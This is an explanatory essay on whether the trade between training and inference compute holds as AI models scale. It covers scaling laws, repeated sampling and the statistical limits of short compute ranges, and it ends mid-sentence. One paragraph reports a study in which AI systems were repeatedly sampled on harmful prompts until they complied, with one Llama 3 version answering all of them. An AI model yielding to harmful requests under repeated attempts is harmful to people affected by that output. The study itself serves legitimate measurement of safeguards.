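# Does the trade between training compute and inference compute stay the same as AI models grow?

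## The trade between training and inference, and what it means for it to hold across scale

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. Inference compute is the number used to run the finished model to get an answer. The two partly substitute for each other. A weaker model that uses a lot of compute per answer can match a stronger model that answers straight away, and a small model with an unusually long training run can match a bigger one that needs more compute per answer. Researchers have measured how much of one kind of compute replaces a given amount of the other, mostly on small models. People who forecast AI progress, or who write rules that apply above some level of training compute, would like to use the same figures for the largest models, but they can do so only if the trade stays the same as models grow.

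### Counting the operations

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model is a network with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and it reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the two approximations that almost everyone now uses, about 2*N* FLOP for each token the model processes in use and about 6*N* for each token in training. The appendix of *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives a short derivation. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass, which processes the token, takes about 2*N* FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass,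 bringing the total to about 6*N*. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* FLOP, and producing an answer takes about 2*N* FLOP times the number of tokens in it, multiplied by the number of answers if the model produces several.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compares two models that, by its formula, reach the same quality. One has 13 billion parameters and 577 billion training tokens, and the other has 8.32 billion parameters and 967 billion training tokens. Training takes 6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 577 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.50 × 10²² FLOP for the larger model and 4.83 × 10²² for the smaller. Running them takes 2.6 × 10¹⁰ and 1.66 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. So the smaller model takes 7% more compute to train and 36% less to run. If users process a trillion tokens, the smaller model uses less compute in total, at 6.49 × 10²² FLOP compared with 7.10 × 10²² for the larger.

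The trillion tokens affect the developer's bill but not the trade itself, which concerns the compute used to produce a single answer. Expected demand only determines which of several equally good models is cheapest over its lifetime.

### Equal-performance curves

Compute varies so widely that researchers measure it in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Two OOM is a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3. On a graph with logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal multiples. If one axis shows training compute and the other shows inference compute per answer, each system is a point. An equal-performance curve connects all the points with the same score, like a contour line on a map. The two models above lie on one such curve, 0.03 OOM apart in training compute and 0.19 OOM apart in inference compute.

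Several methods trade training compute against inference compute. Overtraining uses a smaller model and more data than would minimise training compute, so that the model takes less compute to run. Tree search lets a game-playing program examine more lines of play before it moves, so that a less trained program can compete with a better-trained one. Repeated sampling draws many answers and keeps or counts the correct ones. If each answer has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* is right, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Longer reasoning has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 does.

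### The exchange rate

Write *y* for performance, *t* for the logarithm (base 10) of training compute and *i* for the logarithm of inference compute. Then ∂*y*/∂*t* is the gain in performance per OOM of extra training with inference held fixed, and ∂*y*/∂*i* is the gain per OOM of extra inference with training held fixed. Along an equal-performance curve the two effects must cancel:

(∂*y*/∂*t*) d*t* + (∂*y*/∂*i*) d*i* = 0, so −d*i*/d*t* = (∂*y*/∂*t*) / (∂*y*/∂*i*).

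The ratio on the right is the exchange rate, the number of OOMs of inference compute needed to replace one OOM of training compute. If one OOM of training compute adds 6 points to a score and one OOM of inference compute adds 4, the rate is 1.5. A model with a tenth of the training compute then needs about 32 times the inference compute to reach the same score.

Papers quote this rate in both directions, so the figures here are all converted to OOMs of inference per OOM of training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that ten times more training replaced about fifteen times more search in the game of Hex, a rate of log₁₀ 15, or about 1.2. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) puts one OOM of inference at 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training (the main phase of training), a rate between 1 and 2. The pair of models from Sardana and colleagues gives 0.19/0.03,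 or about 6.4. This rate is much higher because the 13-billion-parameter model is close to the size that minimises training compute. Near that size, a slightly bigger or smaller model does about as well on the same training budget, so ∂*y*/∂*i* is close to zero and the ratio is large. A developer there can save a lot of inference with very little extra training, but can save almost no training by using more inference.

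At some point, then, the trade stops being worth making. The span is the number of orders of magnitude that can be traded before that happens. The cut-off is a matter of choice. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) set it where the rate becomes worse than 6 to 1. The trade is scale-independent if the exchange rate and the span are the same for small and large models when the training recipe, task and inference method are held fixed.

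An error in the compute estimates doesn't change any slope if it is a constant factor. If training really took 7*ND*, for example, every point would shift by the same distance along the axis. The 2*N* approximation, however, has an error that varies with model size, because it leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with those before it. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, the missing part is about *n*/(12*d*) of 2*N*, where *n* is the length of the text in tokens and *d* is the width of the network (how many numbers it carries per token). They could ignore this because most of their runs used 1,024 tokens. But for a chain of reasoning 32,768 tokens long, a network of width 1,024 needs about 3.7 times the compute that 2*N* gives, while one of width 8,192 needs about 1.3 times. A study of long reasoning that relied on 2*N* alone would undercount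 the small model's inference far more than the large one's, and the difference could look like a change in the exchange rate.

### What a flattening score does to the rate

Scores on a test cannot exceed 100%, so gains shrink as models approach the top. This alone does not mean that the trade has changed, because rescaling the score leaves the exchange rate the same. If we replace the score *y* with *z* = *g*(*y*), where *g* is any increasing function, the chain rule gives ∂*z*/∂*t* = *g*′(*y*) ∂*y*/∂*t* and ∂*z*/∂*i* = *g*′(*y*) ∂*y*/∂*i*. The factor *g*′(*y*) cancels in the ratio, so rescaling changes only the labels on the curves.

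A tenfold increase in training compute might add 10 points in the middle of the score range, and a tenfold increase in inference compute might add 7. Near the ceiling, the gains might be 2 points and 1.4. The rate, which is the ratio of the two gains, is 1.43 in both places. It would change if one gain disappeared before the other, for example if extra samples stopped helping while extra training still did. A flattening score makes the rate much harder to measure. With an error of half a point on each gain, gains of 2 and 1.4 points are compatible with any rate from about 0.8 to 2.8. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, makes the related point that sudden jumps in a benchmark score may come from the way the metric transforms performance and don't necessarily mean the model has a new ability.

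The cancellation only covers a function of the whole score. Two metrics that average over questions in different ways can rank systems differently. When they do, no increasing function turns one into the other, and switching between them can move the curves themselves. Suppose a test has two questions. Model A has a 50% chance on each, and model B has 90% on one and 20% on the other. B has the higher average accuracy (55% against 50%), but A does better on the average negative logarithm of the probability of success, where lower is better (0.69 against 0.86). In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fit one of their two models to the logarithmic average and the other to accuracy. Both led them to recommend heavy overtraining, though they recommended more of it when using accuracy.

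### Straight curves, scale independence and transfer

"Ten times more training is worth fifteen times more inference" is a short sentence that people use to mean quite different things.

Holding across scale may mean that an equal-performance curve is straight, so that replacing the second order of magnitude of training takes as much inference as replacing the first. Jones reports roughly this for Hex, down to the point where the search consists of a single position and can't shrink further. For overtraining, the curve bends quite sharply. The rate was about 6.4 between 13 billion and 8.32 billion parameters. Sardana and colleagues also estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model of the same quality would save 1.7 × 10²² FLOP over 2 trillion tokens of use, which implies about 5.2 × 10²² FLOP of training. That puts the rate between 8.32 billion and 7 billion parameters somewhere between 2 and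 3.

The sentence may also mean that the curve keeps its shape and span from one performance level to the next, so that the curve for weak models could be slid onto the curve for strong ones without turning or stretching it. This is scale independence, and it can hold whether the curve is bent or straight. For four invented families of models, the table shows the OOM of inference needed to replace the first and then the second OOM of training, starting from a model with 10²¹ FLOP of training and from one with 10²⁵.

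| Family | From 10²¹: first, second | From 10²⁵: first, second | Straight? | Scale-independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2, 1.2 | yes | yes |
| Q | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | no | yes |
| R | 1.2, 1.2 | 2, 2 | yes | no |
| S | 1, 2 | 1, impossible | no | no |

In family S the rate on the first OOM is the same at both scales and only the span shrinks, so measuring a single OOM of exchange would not distinguish Q from S. Ord offers a rule of thumb that adds 0.7 times the OOM of inference to the OOM of pre-training. This rule is family P with a rate of 1.43 and an unlimited span, so it assumes both straight curves and scale independence. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas.

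Bent curves can also make comparisons between model sizes misleading. If a researcher measures the rate for small models close to the size that minimises training compute, and for large models that are already heavily overtrained, the rates will differ even if the two curves are identical, because the measurements come from different places on the curve.

The rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute may also change as training increases. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a linear model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which the return to extra inference trials improves with training for a while and then levels off. A rate measured early in the training of such a model would be wrong later on.

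Finally, people may mean that the rate carries over to another task or inference method. This is transfer, and it can fail at a single model size. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, and ten times more training data, at the same model size, raises this to twice in a thousand. Two samples from the original model do equally well, so the rate is log₁₀ 2, or 0.3. On another kind of problem, the same extra training might raise the chance from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Matching that takes ten samples, so the rate is 1. Both figures assume a reliable way to pick out the correct sample, without which the ten samples may help very little. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which studies a solvable model where a reward function chooses among samples, finds that the advantage of inference over training shrinks as the task gets harder.

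A failure of transfer is not evidence against scale independence. It is easily mistaken for such evidence because researchers tend to give small models easy tasks and large models hard ones, so task difficulty rises with model size.

### Why the question arose

The published rates come from a few model sizes, but people apply them to much larger models. Jones trained about 200 agents to play the board game Hex, each with at most 10¹⁷ FLOP. Ord cites that work, along with Epoch AI's report, for his range "on the current margins". He then gives the example of a model with 10²⁴ FLOP of training that performs like one with 10²⁷ after a 10,000-fold increase in inference. That example starts seven OOM above the largest Hex agent. Villalobos and Atkinson had data from language models, but they had low confidence in their finding that the trade was independent of scale for one form of repeated sampling,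 because the data covered few OOM. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still cites their span of 1 to 2 OOM, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) cites them for a one-for-one exchange.

More recent work has the same gap. Roberts and colleagues fitted their curves to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on tasks they chose to be simple enough for such small models, and extended the predictions to 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if their largest model had trained on their largest dataset, about 120 billion tokens, it would have used only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the last four orders of magnitude of the forecast lie beyond every model in the fit.

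## What the standard formulas imply about scale

Researchers usually estimate the trade by fitting a formula to some models and calculating the exchange rate from it. For overtraining, the usual formula makes the trade the same at every scale by construction, so a good fit doesn't show whether real models behave that way. In the formula for repeated sampling, whether the trade stays the same depends on how training changes a model's chance of solving each problem.

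### The Chinchilla law and its equal-loss curves

A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced a model named Chinchilla, is the source of the formula that most later work uses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

As before, *N* and *D* are the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from too few parameters, and the third is from too little data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives *A* ≈ 406.4, *B* ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, from a fit to more than 400 models.

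To get an equal-performance curve, fix the excess loss ε = *L* − *E* and let *s* be the share of it that comes from having too few parameters. Then *A*/*N*^α = *s*ε and *B*/*D*^β = (1 − *s*)ε, which give

*N* = (*A*/*s*ε)^(1/α) and *D* = (*B*/(1 − *s*)ε)^(1/β).

Changing *s* moves along one curve, and changing ε moves to another. Training compute, 6*ND*, is smallest where *s* equals *s*\* = β/(α + β), or 0.452 with these constants. If *N*\* and *D*\* are the parameters and tokens at that point, then dividing gives

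*N*/*N*\* = (*s*\*/*s*)^(1/α) and *D*/*D*\* = ((1 − *s*\*)/(1 − *s*))^(1/β).

The excess loss cancels out. Suppose we start with the model that reaches a given loss with the least training compute, then shrink it while holding the loss fixed. Training compute rises by a factor that depends only on how many times smaller the model becomes. Halving the excess loss takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the data, which moves the curve 0.89 OOM along the inference axis and 1.96 OOM along the training axis without changing its shape. This is true for any positive α and β. Anyone who fits this law will therefore find scale independence, however the models actually behaved, because a sum of two power laws can't express anything else.

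Each further saving in inference compute requires more extra training compute than the last. If *s* is the share of the excess loss that comes from having too few parameters, the marginal rate is α*s*/(β(1 − *s*)) − 1 OOM of extra training compute per OOM of inference compute saved. This rate is zero at the optimum and reaches 6 at *s* = 0.852. Moving from the first point to the second saves 0.81 OOM of inference compute and takes 1.22 OOM more training compute. The first 0.4 OOM of that saving takes only 0.16 OOM, while the next 0.4 takes about 1.0. No amount of data can save more than 1.02 OOM of inference compute, because at that point the loss from having too few parameters accounts for all of the excess loss.

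Villalobos and Atkinson use the same law and the same 6-to-1 cut-off, and find that 1.2 OOM of extra inference compute saves 0.7 OOM of training compute. The small difference probably comes from where they start measuring. Right next to the optimum, saving one OOM of training compute takes more than 6 OOM of inference compute, so a cut-off that applies in both directions excludes a short stretch there. Without that stretch, the law gives 1.21 OOM of inference and 0.71 OOM of training, which matches their table.

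Even for small models, the far end of this span is an extrapolation. The model there uses about 700 times as many training tokens per parameter as the model that takes the least compute to train. If that model uses 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did, the overtrained one uses about 14,000. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, the original runs used models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. Training the smallest model on the largest dataset would have given only about 7,100 tokens per parameter.

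The best ratio of tokens to parameters can also change with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio grows as training compute to the power (α − β)/(α + β). That power is about 0.10 here, so increasing training compute by four orders of magnitude raises the ratio about 2.4 times. This growth changes the direction in which the curve slides but not its shape. But a researcher who trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter would start from a slightly different place on each curve, and could mistake that difference for a change in the rate.

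The standard formulas predict loss, but users care about scores on tasks. If a score depends only on loss, the trade-off curves stay the same and are just labeled by score instead of loss. Forecasters often assume this when they convert loss into accuracy with an S-shaped function. But Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite cases in which accuracy stalls while loss keeps improving. Two models with equal loss may then not be equally good at the task.

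### When parameters and data interact

Under the Chinchilla law, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a large model as for a small one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this directly by estimating slopes from hundreds of training runs. They found that increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest. They proposed a law with one more constant, *k*:

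*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

When *k* = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. On the two main sets of runs, the best fit had *k* between 0.31 and 0.45.

They then tested whether low-compute runs could predict high-compute ones. They sorted runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, and refitted every law to the rest. On the 112 held-out runs, the average error in predicted loss was 0.60% for the coupled law and 2.34% for the Chinchilla law. On three runs of about 10²² FLOP, well beyond their own training grid, the errors were 0.70% and 5.17%. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla law predicted poorly. It tested predictions across compute gaps of up to 50-fold, and the errors grew as the gap widened. On code and on the original Chinchilla measurements,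 however, the fitted *k* was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the coupled and Chinchilla laws were about equally accurate.

The interaction between parameters and data in this formula does not break the scale independence derived above. Fixing the loss still fixes the sum inside the brackets, so the equal-loss curves have the same form as before, and raising the sum to a power changes only the loss that each curve represents. The size of the span changes, however, because α and β take different values once *k* is free. The table applies the 6-to-1 cut-off, starting from the model that takes the least compute to train, to several published fits, including the additive fit to 117 code models in *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025). The "Farseer runs" are a public set of models from *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), to which Videau and colleagues refitted both laws.

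| Runs and law | α | β | Inference saved (OOM) | Extra training (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla runs, additive | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| Code runs, additive | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| Farseer runs, additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 1.45 |
| Farseer runs, coupled | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Videau and colleagues' runs, additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Videau and colleagues' runs, coupled | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

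Every row describes a trade that stays exactly the same at all scales, but the size of that trade differs between rows by a factor of more than two. Predicting loss well is much easier than getting the span right. On the Farseer runs, the additive law's loss predictions were only 2.34% off for the high-compute models, but if the coupled law is right, the additive law still overstated the inference worth saving by almost half.

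Scale independence breaks if an exponent changes with model size, as it does in the Farseer law of Li and colleagues. The law's data term is *B*(*N*)/*D*^*a*(*N*), where both the coefficient and the exponent depend on the number of parameters, *N*. By their published formula, the exponent *a* is about 0.46 at 10⁸ parameters, 0.31 at 10⁹ and 0.19 at 10¹⁰. The excess loss therefore no longer cancels, and the curve can change shape. Li and colleagues tested the law on six models outside the range of the fit, including one with 25.1 billion parameters. The average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla law.

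The span could therefore change with scale under the Farseer law, but it seems to change very little. With the rounded published coefficients, the 6-to-1 span is 0.6 to 0.7 OOM of inference for 0.9 to 1.0 OOM of training, when the model needing the least training compute uses roughly 2 × 10¹⁹, 10²¹ or 2 × 10²² FLOP. The other terms in the formula largely offset the falling exponent. This is better evidence for scale independence than any fit of the Chinchilla law, because the Farseer law allows the span to change with scale.

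The slopes that Videau and colleagues estimated also give modest support to the idea that the exchange rate for overtraining stays the same as models grow. That rate depends only on how steeply the loss falls with parameters compared with how steeply it falls with data. On logarithmic axes, both slopes followed nearly straight lines, and if they were exactly straight, the equal-loss curves would all have the same shape. The runs cover 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about three and a half orders of magnitude of training compute.

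Researchers agree less about where on the curve a large model sits. Li and colleagues concluded that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with training compute. Videau and colleagues found that it falls in runs from the same public set but rises in their own runs. Their additive fit to the Farseer runs, extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while their other estimates give 20 to 40. A model of that size trained on 100 tokens per parameter would be undertrained if the first estimate is right and overtrained if the others are. So even if every curve has the same shape, nobody can determine the exchange rate for that model without knowing which estimate is right.

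### Repeated sampling on a single problem

If a model has success chance *p* per sample, its chance of at least one success in *k* samples (*k* now counts samples) is pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Raising pass@k to 90% takes ln(0.1)/ln(1 − *p*) samples, which is close to 2.3/*p* when *p* is small. The exact formula gives about 2,301 samples at *p* = 0.001, 229 at *p* = 0.01 and 45 at *p* = 0.05.

A smaller model also produces each sample more cheaply. If developers increase parameters and data at equal rates, as the original Chinchilla analysis recommends, the number of parameters grows as the square root of training compute *C*. The inference compute needed for 90% success is then proportional to √*C*/*p*, as long as answers have the same length, and the exchange rate is

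rate = (d log *p* / d log *C*) − ½.

Suppose the three success chances above belong to three models, each with ten times the training compute of the one before. The middle model needs 5.1 times as many samples as the largest, but each sample takes about a third as much compute, so the rate is 0.21. The smallest model needs ten times as many samples as the middle one, so the rate between those two is 0.50. The rates differ because *p* rose tenfold with the first OOM of training compute and only fivefold with the second.

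The rate stays constant only if *p* grows as a fixed power of training compute. If *p* is proportional to *C*^γ, the rate is γ − ½ at every scale. A rate of 1.2, like the one Jones found in Hex, would need γ = 1.7, so ten times as much training compute would have to make a correct answer 50 times more likely. If γ is below ½, there is no trade, because the smaller model takes less compute both to train and to run, even with the extra samples.

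A power law can't continue indefinitely, because *p* can't exceed 1. One simple alternative is an S-curve (a logistic curve in log *C*) that behaves like *C*^γ while *p* is small and then levels off. The rate for a 90% target then becomes γ*p*/(−ln(1 − *p*)) − ½. With γ = 1.7, the rate is 1.2 while *p* is tiny, 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and 0.2 when *p* is 0.9. A researcher who measured only weak models on a hard problem would see a constant rate and no sign that it falls as *p* rises.

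### Tests that mix easy and hard problems

On a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks by the same factor with every extra sample, so it falls exponentially. But the average failure rate over a whole test often falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of samples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this to differences in difficulty among the problems.

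After *k* samples, the problems that remain unsolved are roughly those with a per-sample success chance *p* below 1/*k*. If the fraction of problems with *p* below *x* is proportional to *x*^*b* when *x* is small, the unsolved fraction is roughly proportional to *k*^−*b* when *k* is large. For example, if *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *b* is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), so 9 samples leave 10% unsolved and 99 samples leave 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power-law tail of hard problems is sufficient for the failure rate to fall as a power of *k* and, under mild conditions, necessary.

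The amount of inference compute needed to reduce failures depends heavily on the exponent *b*. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes 10 times as many samples if *b* is 1, 100 times as many if *b* is 0.5, and over 2,000 times as many if *b* is 0.3.

The explanation was tested on two sets of data. In one, Pythia models, a family of open language models, attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, well-known AI systems faced repeated attempts to make them answer 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on each individual problem or prompt fell exponentially with more attempts, as the theory predicts, and the distribution of success rates generally had the tail that the theory requires. The exception was a version of Meta's Llama 3 that answered every harmful prompt within the sampling budget. It had no tail of very hard prompts, so its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

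Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the tail may exist because people design tests with a range of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to publish a neat power law. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of success from zero with 10,000 samples, so the exponent for very large numbers of samples depends partly on the curve that researchers choose for the unseen part of the tail.

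The constants in these power laws are specific to one model and one test, and training could change them in two ways. If more training multiplies every small *p* by the same factor *m*, the exponent *b* stays the same, and the weaker model needs *m* times as many samples to match the stronger one, just as it would on a single problem. But training might help hard problems proportionally more, for example by raising *p* from 0.0001 to 0.01 on one problem and from 0.01 to 0.1 on another. Here each new value is the square root of the old one, which doubles *b*.

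When two models have different exponents, the exchange rate between their samples depends on the performance target. For example, if a large model's failure measure is 0.5*k*^−0.6 and a small model's is 0.8*k*^−0.4, the small model needs about 3 samples to match one from the large model, but about 3,200 to match 100. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* predicts a change of this sort early in training. Any law that combines training and sampling, such as those that Roberts and colleagues fitted, needs an assumption about how *b* changes, and its forecasts for large models will depend on it.

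### What theories of inference scaling add

Two recent theories go beyond the case of independent samples with a perfect checker. Neither gives a number usable for a large language model, but they suggest reasons the trade might change with scale.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues treat reasoning as a random walk through a network of skills. Training determines which skills the model has, and harder skills build on simpler ones. From a simplified version of this model, they derive formulas for how often several methods succeed and how much compute they use. The methods include step-by-step reasoning, searching over several lines of reasoning, choosing the best of many answers and majority voting. In these formulas, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, as researchers often observe. If that slope were the same for every model, and each tenfold increase in training compute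 also added a fixed number of percentage points to accuracy, the exchange rate between training and inference compute would be constant.

But in their theory, the best method depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. The rate could then shift as models grow because people switch methods, even if the rate for each method stayed the same. Reasoning can also make progress possible on a task where adding parameters barely helps any more, so a little extra inference there replaces a great deal of training. These results depend on the assumed structure of skills. The theory reproduces patterns that people had already seen, which is encouraging but a weaker test than predicting new ones.

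*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* focuses on how to choose among the samples. In its model, the right answer to each question is a number, a trained system draws *k* guesses, and a judge favours guesses close to its own estimate of the answer. With a perfect judge that always picks the closest guess, the squared error falls as 1/*k*², because the nearest of *k* random guesses usually lies at a distance proportional to 1/*k* from the target. The exponent of 2 doesn't depend on the amount of training data, as long as guesses near the right answer are possible. In this model, then, more training changes the error for a given number of samples, but not how quickly the error falls as samples are added. In the test with mixed difficulty, by contrast, the exponent itself can change.

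With a poor judge, the error starts to rise beyond some number of samples, because more samples make it more likely that one of them suits the judge's mistake. The paper reports a similar optimum in experiments with two small language models on school mathematics problems. With unlimited samples and a judge that always picks the guess it scores highest, the system gives the judge's own answer, so its error can't fall below the judge's. If developers keep the same judge while they train better models, the gain from extra sampling must shrink, and it disappears once a single guess is as accurate as the judge. For the span to stay constant, the judge would have to improve along with the model.

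## How little a narrow range of compute can show

Theory doesn't determine whether the exchange rate between training and inference compute changes with scale, so we need experiments to find out. An experiment that covers two orders of magnitude of compute can measure the rate fairly well, but it provides very little evidence about whether the rate changes. It often can't distinguish between formulas whose predictions differ greatly at a few orders of magnitude more compute.

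### Slopes and forecasts

Suppose a researcher trains five models at evenly spaced points on a logarithmic compute axis and fits a straight line to their scores. Chance affects each score a little, through the random starting values of the parameters, the order of the training data and the choice of test questions. If the researcher repeated the whole experiment, the slope would come out slightly different. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and roughly 95% of repetitions give a slope within two standard errors of the true one. For a straight line,

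SE(slope) = σ / √Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²,

where σ is the typical noise in one score, *x* is a run's position on the axis and *x̄* is the average position. If the same five runs cover three times the range, every distance from the average triples and the standard error falls to a third. Getting the same improvement without widening the range would take nine times as many runs, because the error falls only with the square root of their number.

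Suppose ten times more training compute raises the score by 1.0, and the noise in each run's score has a standard deviation of 0.3. The slope estimated from five runs spaced evenly over two orders of magnitude of compute then has a standard error of 0.19, compared with 0.06 if the runs span six orders of magnitude.

A forecast gets less accurate the further it is from the runs it is based on. When a line is fitted to *n* runs, its height at a distance *d* from their average position has a standard error of σ√(1/*n* + *d*²/Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²). For the five runs over 2 OOM, the standard error is 0.13 in the middle, 0.23 at either end and 0.96 at 5 OOM above the middle, which is nearly as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in training. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe the same growth in error for forecasts of loss. They add that having to estimate the loss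 floor as well creates further uncertainty, which is linked to the uncertainty in the slope.

The runs at the two ends of the range have the most influence on the slope, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out for scaling laws in *Small-Scale Experiments*. The interactive page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* illustrates this by predicting the results of runs of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP from smaller runs and letting readers remove the largest of those smaller runs. The predictions get worse when readers remove the largest run, and the fit collapses as they remove more.

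### Measuring a change in the exchange rate

To ask whether the exchange rate changes, a researcher needs a formula that lets it change. The simplest is

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*i* + *b*₁₂*ti*,

with *t* and *i*, the logarithms of training and inference compute, measured from the centre of the data. If *b*₁₂ is zero, each OOM of inference adds *b*₂ to the score however much training the model has had, and the exchange rate is *b*₁/*b*₂ everywhere. Otherwise the return to inference is *b*₂ + *b*₁₂*t*, which rises or falls as training grows. Statisticians call a term like *b*₁₂ an interaction.

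We can estimate how the return to inference changes with training compute by measuring that return in weak models and in strong ones, then dividing the difference by the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute between them. A short inference range makes both returns uncertain, and dividing by a short training range magnifies that uncertainty. The standard error therefore depends on the product of the two ranges. On a full grid, it is σ/√(Σ*t*² × Σ*i*²), where each sum runs over the levels on one axis.

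Suppose an experiment tests five levels of training compute and five of inference compute, giving 25 results, with noise of 0.3, *b*₁ = 1.0 and *b*₂ = 0.7. If each axis covers 2 OOM, the levels are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and their squares add up to 2.5. The standard error of *b*₁₂ is then 0.3/2.5 = 0.12. The exchange rate at the centre is 1.43 with a standard error of about 0.2, which looks reasonably precise. The table shows what happens 5 OOM of training compute above the centre if the fitted interaction is exactly zero.

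| Training range | Inference range | Standard error of *b*₁₂ | Return to inference 5 OOM up, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM | 2 OOM | 0.12 | −0.49 to 1.89 |
| 2 OOM | 6 OOM | 0.040 | 0.30 to 1.10 |
| 6 OOM | 2 OOM | 0.040 | 0.27 to 1.13 |
| 6 OOM | 6 OOM | 0.013 | 0.56 to 0.84 |

With the narrow grid, the return to inference could be anywhere from negative, meaning extra inference makes answers worse, to 2.7 times its measured value. Interactions of 0.1 and −0.1 are both less than one standard error from zero, yet they imply exchange rates of 0.83 and 5 at that scale. Tripling both ranges divides the standard error by nine. Matching that within the narrow grid would take 2,025 results, 81 times as many. A researcher who studies a single model size can't estimate *b*₁₂, however many answers they draw, because Σ*t*² is zero.

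Suppose the return to inference does shrink to nothing 5 OOM up, so that *b*₁₂ is −0.14. A standard significance test on the narrow grid would detect this about 21% of the time. The other 79% of the time, the researcher would report no significant change. If nothing were changing, the researcher would report the same thing 95% of the time, so finding no change in such data is only weak evidence that there is none.

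Real experiments are usually less informative than this example. The 25 results come from only five trained models, which may differ by chance in how much they gain from extra inference. If that gain varies between models by 0.1 per OOM, the standard error of *b*₁₂ rises to about 0.14, and further testing on the same five models cannot bring it below 0.06.

Flattening scores are also a problem, because they make *b*₁₂ nonzero even when the exchange rate is constant. To tell flattening from a real change in the rate, the researcher has to add terms in *t*² and *i*² and check whether the ratio of the returns changes. With these terms added, the estimated change in the exchange rate per tenfold increase in training compute has a standard error of about 0.48 on the narrow grid, which is a third of the rate itself.

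### Curves that look alike over a short range

These standard errors assume that the researcher has chosen the right formula. Over 2 OOM, quite different formulas can fit equally well.

An S-curve is almost straight in the middle. Suppose a score follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), with *x* in OOM. Between *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, the score rises from 27% to 73%, and the best straight line through five evenly spaced points is within 0.6 percentage points of each. At *x* = 2, the line gives 97% and the curve gives 88%. At *x* = 3, the line gives 120%, which is impossible. Few experiments could detect a gap of 0.6 points, so researchers with data only from the middle could rarely tell that the score doesn't follow a straight line.

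With loss, the main trouble is the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. Nobody observes the floor directly, and a different guess about it changes the fitted exponent. Here are two laws, with *x* again in OOM of compute from the centre of the data:

*L* = 1.7 + 1.000 × 10^(−0.150*x*)

*L* = 1.5 + 1.205 × 10^(−0.125*x*)

Between *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, the two laws never differ by more than about 0.2%. But their exponents differ by a sixth, and reaching a loss of 1.9 takes nearly seven times as much compute under the first law as under the second. Enough compute would bring the loss down to 1.6 under the second law, but no amount would under the first.

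The exponent may also change at some scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for this, borrowed from astrophysics. With a single change, or break, it is

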